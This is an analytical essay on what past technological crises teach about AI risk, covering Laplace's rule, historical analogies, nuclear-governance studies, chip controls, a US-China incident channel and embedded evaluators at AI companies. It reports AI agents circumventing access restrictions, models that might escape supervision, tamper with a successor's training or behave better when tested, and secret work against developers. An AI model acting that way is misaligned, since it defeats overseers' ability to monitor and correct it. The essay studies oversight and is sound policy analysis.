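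Halting trade on a stock exchange stops a runaway trading program because the program does not look for another exchange. Fixing a software flaw stops a worm because the worm cannot invent a new attack. An AI agent that could look for other routes and invent new attacks would weaken both defences. If it also helped to train the next model, it might pass on the same tendency before anyone noticed. The agent that got past OpenAI's limits on internet access in September 2026 is evidence that agents can get around restrictions, but the idea that they could pass this tendency on to later models is still a conjecture.

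## What past cases can prove, and which remedies carry over to AI

According to premise 4, the record of how people coped with past technologies is a poor guide to one without precedent. We might use that record to estimate how likely we are to cope with a new technology, or to learn which remedies work. It is a poor guide to that likelihood even for technologies with precedents. Whether a past remedy will work for a new technology depends on why it worked before.

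### Why a clean record says little about the odds

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record. Suppose that every major technological transition carries the same chance of ruin and that the outcomes don't affect one another. Suppose also that, before looking at history, we consider every value of that chance from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of surviving n transitions in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of surviving n + 1 is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that survivors of n transitions also survive the next one. The rest is the chance of ruin:

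chance of ruin in the next transition = 1/(n + 2)

After four transitions without ruin, the formula puts the chance of ruin at 17 per cent, and after ten, at 8 per cent. But these figures depend mostly on the starting assumption, since the formula gives 50 per cent with no history at all. A handful of cases hardly changes a lower starting estimate. Someone who was sure from the start that the chance was below 10 per cent, and considered all the lower values equally likely, would begin with an average of 5 per cent. Four survivals would reduce that to 4.7 per cent, and ten to 4.1 per cent.

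The answer also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases we count as trials. If some of the trials ended in ruin, under Laplace's rule we add one to the number that did, add two to the total number of trials, and divide the first sum by the second.

| What we count as a trial | Record | Chance of ruin next time |
|---|---|---|
| The industrial towns, 1914, nuclear missiles and 2008 | Four survived | 17% |
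| The same four, with the First World War counted as ruin | Three survived, one failed | 33% |
| Suleyman's 24 earlier general-purpose technologies | 24 survived | 4% |
| Only technologies that could have killed much of humanity, taken here to be nuclear weapons | One survived | 33% |

Even for a single case, the estimated risk depends on how we divide the case into trials, and we can't tell from the history which division to choose. About 66 years have passed since engineers put nuclear warheads on intercontinental missiles. If we treat that period as one trial, the chance of ruin in the next 66 years is 33 per cent, but if we treat it as 66 one-year trials, the chance is about 50 per cent.

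Survivors also can't find ruin in their own past. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each go through four dangerous transitions. If each transition carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, about 960 survive all four. If the chance is 50 per cent, only about 60 do. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation would find the same record of four transitions and no extinction.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk. Some say it is, because far more civilisations survive when the risk is low. Others say it is no evidence at all, because nobody could have observed anything else. This problem applies only to disasters that leave nobody to study them. People can count wars, bank failures and false alarms, so these are better evidence about AI than humanity's survival.

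### How officials use the past

People who reason from history usually compare the present with one memorable case rather than calculate odds. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the comparisons President Lyndon Johnson's government made when it decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Khong found that the most influential comparison was with Korea, where American troops had driven back a communist invasion in 1950. It affected how the government fought as well as its decision to fight. Because China had entered the Korean War when American forces came near its border, officials chose gradual bombing over heavier attacks that might bring China in again.

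George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued that the United States had three things in Korea that it lacked in South Vietnam: a mandate from the United Nations, a fairly stable government to support and an open invasion to repel. He preferred a comparison with the French, who had lost a war in Vietnam in 1954, but his colleagues did not think the United States would repeat France's failure. Ball had checked the popular comparison with Korea against the facts, but his example is not an argument against using analogies, because he used one himself.

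Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended that habit in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, and then to list how the present resembles and differs from any past case that comes to mind. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at an American army base, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, but no pandemic came, and some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis. A list of differences would have included the fact that the virus had not spread beyond the base.

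The same exercise is useful for the comparisons people most often make with AI:

| Comparison | A likeness | A difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with aliens | AI may reason in ways unlike ours | People build AI, train it on human writing and can alter it |
| The brain | Larger networks tend to be more capable | Engineers can read every connection in a model, but not in a human brain |
| The neocortex, the brain's newest layer | A more capable system can serve simpler, older goals | People own their brains, while companies own most AI |
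| Climate change | Everyone gains from restraint, but each country bears the cost of its own | Scientists agree on the cause of warming, but not on how dangerous AI is |
| Electricity | Almost every industry can use it | Every power station supplies the same current, but two AI models may give different answers |
| The Industrial Revolution | Workers and owners dispute who should gain | Steam engines replaced muscle rather than thought |
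| Nuclear fission | Rivals race, and a scarce input offers a point of control | Hidden missiles can survive an attack, but data centres are easy to hit |

None of the seven past cases matches AI closely, but they differ from it in different ways. A regulator who uses several is therefore less likely to overlook a difference than one who relies on a favourite.

### Forty-three studies of one history

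Researchers have explored the nuclear comparison in the most detail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four problem areas.

The first area is the early development of a technology that may transform the world. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets. He concludes that AI companies should not postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be too close behind for them to have time for it.

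A second group of studies deals with international security. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors base a strategy called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" on the vulnerability of data centres. Under this strategy, states deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Stafford and colleagues model a race between rivals and find that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages companies to deploy less mature systems sooner.

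Hatz's third area is international institutions and agreements. Many authors discuss an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most stress that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful and argues that inspection could work if it focused on chips. The fourth area is safety regulation within a country. The models include the rules for nuclear power stations, whose operators must show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, and the laws that decide who pays after an accident.

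Across these areas, Hatz finds three uses for the analogy that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. It provides concepts such as deterrence and warnings from policies that failed, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. The warnings seem the most useful, since we learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The value of bold precedents is more doubtful, because the Baruch Plan for international control got a hearing but the Soviet Union rejected it.

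The review can't show how often these lessons are right. Hatz included only works that make recommendations for AI, leaving out any that examined the analogy and recommended nothing. The 43 studies of nuclear history also all draw on a single case, a limitation that Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars she covers, call the n = 1 problem.

### Why a mechanism can carry over when the odds do not

One case can still show how something works. A second sensor helped to stop the nuclear false alarms because satellites and radars rarely make the same mistake. This explanation doesn't depend on how many false alarms there were, and the same reasoning applies to smoke detectors. To use the lesson, we need to know whether the new situation meets the condition that made the remedy work, but not how likely a disaster is.

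Premise 4 is therefore too broad. A new technology makes past remedies unreliable only where it removes the conditions they depended on. Five remedies recur in the historical cases: buying time, breaking links, avoiding uniformity, controlling a scarce input and building response capacity. In 2026, governments and companies proposed or began a version of each for AI.

### Buying time

A pause is useful only if someone notices the danger early enough and the harm doesn't grow while people decide what to do. Share prices can't fall on a closed exchange, but no similar halt stopped lenders from abandoning Lehman Brothers. AI training can be paused fairly well, because a company can stop a training run and resume it later, though its rivals may keep training. A computer attack already in progress would continue while people decided how to respond.

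The time available is also shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. At that rate, models improve as much during a three-month safety review as they previously did in six months. Amodei called for a slower pace during the assessment, on 12 September, so we can't tell from the estimate whether his appeal had any effect.

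The danger is also hard to notice. Anthropic sets an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the warning came late, although no harm followed.

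The United States and China are trying to copy the Cold War hotline. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a dialogue had begun and the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes the channel as still planned. Bessent also said the two governments expected to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

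The nuclear hotline was useful because each government knew what its own missiles were doing. The US and Chinese governments can't be sure they know what their AI companies' models are doing. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have such laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. Even with a direct line to Beijing, US officials might therefore learn about an incident from news reports rather than from the company involved.

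The condition is easier to meet for military decisions, where governments do control the machines. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. During the false alarm of June 1980, American officers were involved at every step and still took half an hour to stand down.

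### Breaking links

After the false alarms, NORAD moved its software tests to a separate site so that a simulated attack could not reach the live screens. This kind of barrier works if engineers know where the two systems connect and nothing behind the barrier tries to get around it. It is less reliable for AI agents than for test data because agents sometimes look for a way around.

A barrier for AI also has to be in place early. Outside testers have usually examined models shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model inside a company might escape supervision or tamper with its successor's training long before any customer uses it. Apollo sells monitoring software and runs evaluations,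 so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often barriers fail. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

The old remedy of breaking links still works for customers, who can do it at their own end. Maersk kept ships moving after NotPetya because its staff could take orders by hand. A hospital or bank can likewise keep staff who can work without AI, and have them practise doing so. This works regardless of the AI agent's abilities, but the hospital or bank must keep paying for skills it rarely uses.

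### Avoiding uniformity

A second safety check, like a second loan in a mortgage pool, helps much more if it fails for different reasons from the first.

OpenAI's plan partly meets this condition. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups that will work inside the company. Goodfire will study what happens within a model during training. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI's own staff use. Goodfire might detect intentions that a model hides in conversation, much as a radar could expose a satellite's mistake.

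But the groups share some weaknesses. A model that detects a test may behave better during it, which could mislead several evaluators at once. All four groups depend on the same company for access and records. METR also assesses Anthropic, so a problem its methods miss could go undetected at both companies.

### Controlling a scarce input

Controls on enriched uranium and plutonium work because both are hard to make and possible to detect. Advanced chips, their nearest equivalent for AI, are also hard to make. But Girish Sastry and others, whose work Hatz describes, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing trained models could undermine controls on chips.

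Chip controls also weaken with time in a way that uranium controls do not. If the efficiency of AI training triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 27,000 chips today will need about 1,000 in three years. A country that cannot buy 27,000 chips may still get 1,000. The controls can delay a particular capability but probably can't keep it from spreading.

American policy now seems to aim roughly at delay. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell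 chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

Nuclear controls also depended on a political condition. Benjamin Boudreaux, another scholar in Hatz's review, argues that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting the weapons. The chip rules, by contrast, are an American measure against China. The state-run Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rules. The chip rules may therefore make the warning channel harder to build, because China has less reason to share information with a country that is trying to hold it back.

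### Building response capacity

Knowing about a harm leads to a remedy only if somebody has the power and money to act. British officials had counted the deaths in industrial towns by the early 1840s, but most towns did not spend heavily on sewers until voters supported the spending about thirty years later.

The main 2026 proposal for improving knowledge is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with much of an employee's access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. OpenAI's evaluators have narrower terms, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

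| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with about the same access as the company's risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
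| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Can explain the conditions and limitations of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks, to review OpenAI's alignment tests | Will share its findings with the company and the public |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of groups but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. The terms support this, since Apollo's access has a narrower scope. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

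METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which was separate from the embedded programme, shows the value and limits of access. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's research had accelerated, which outsiders could not have discovered on their own. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

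Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish. Even resident bank examiners were not enough in 2008, when Citigroup needed a rescue despite having federal supervisory staff on site. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

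The American government has not supplied the missing power. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord doesn't require them to report problems to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a system for reporting incidents, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to enforce its recommendations.

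The main US federal centre for testing AI is also short of money. Its budget is $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the British AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has broad authority over technology companies and has recently demanded safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. Its weakness is that it divides supervision among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety.

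Many writers expect that only an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would create the political will to fill these gaps. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of the atomic bombings persuaded leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. When President Eisenhower proposed the international nuclear agency in 1953, he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and to let the United States shape the rules. AI companies and governments have similar motives for accepting some oversight now. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, has a commercial reason to appear trustworthy, but that is a weaker reason to give an outsider the power to stop its work.
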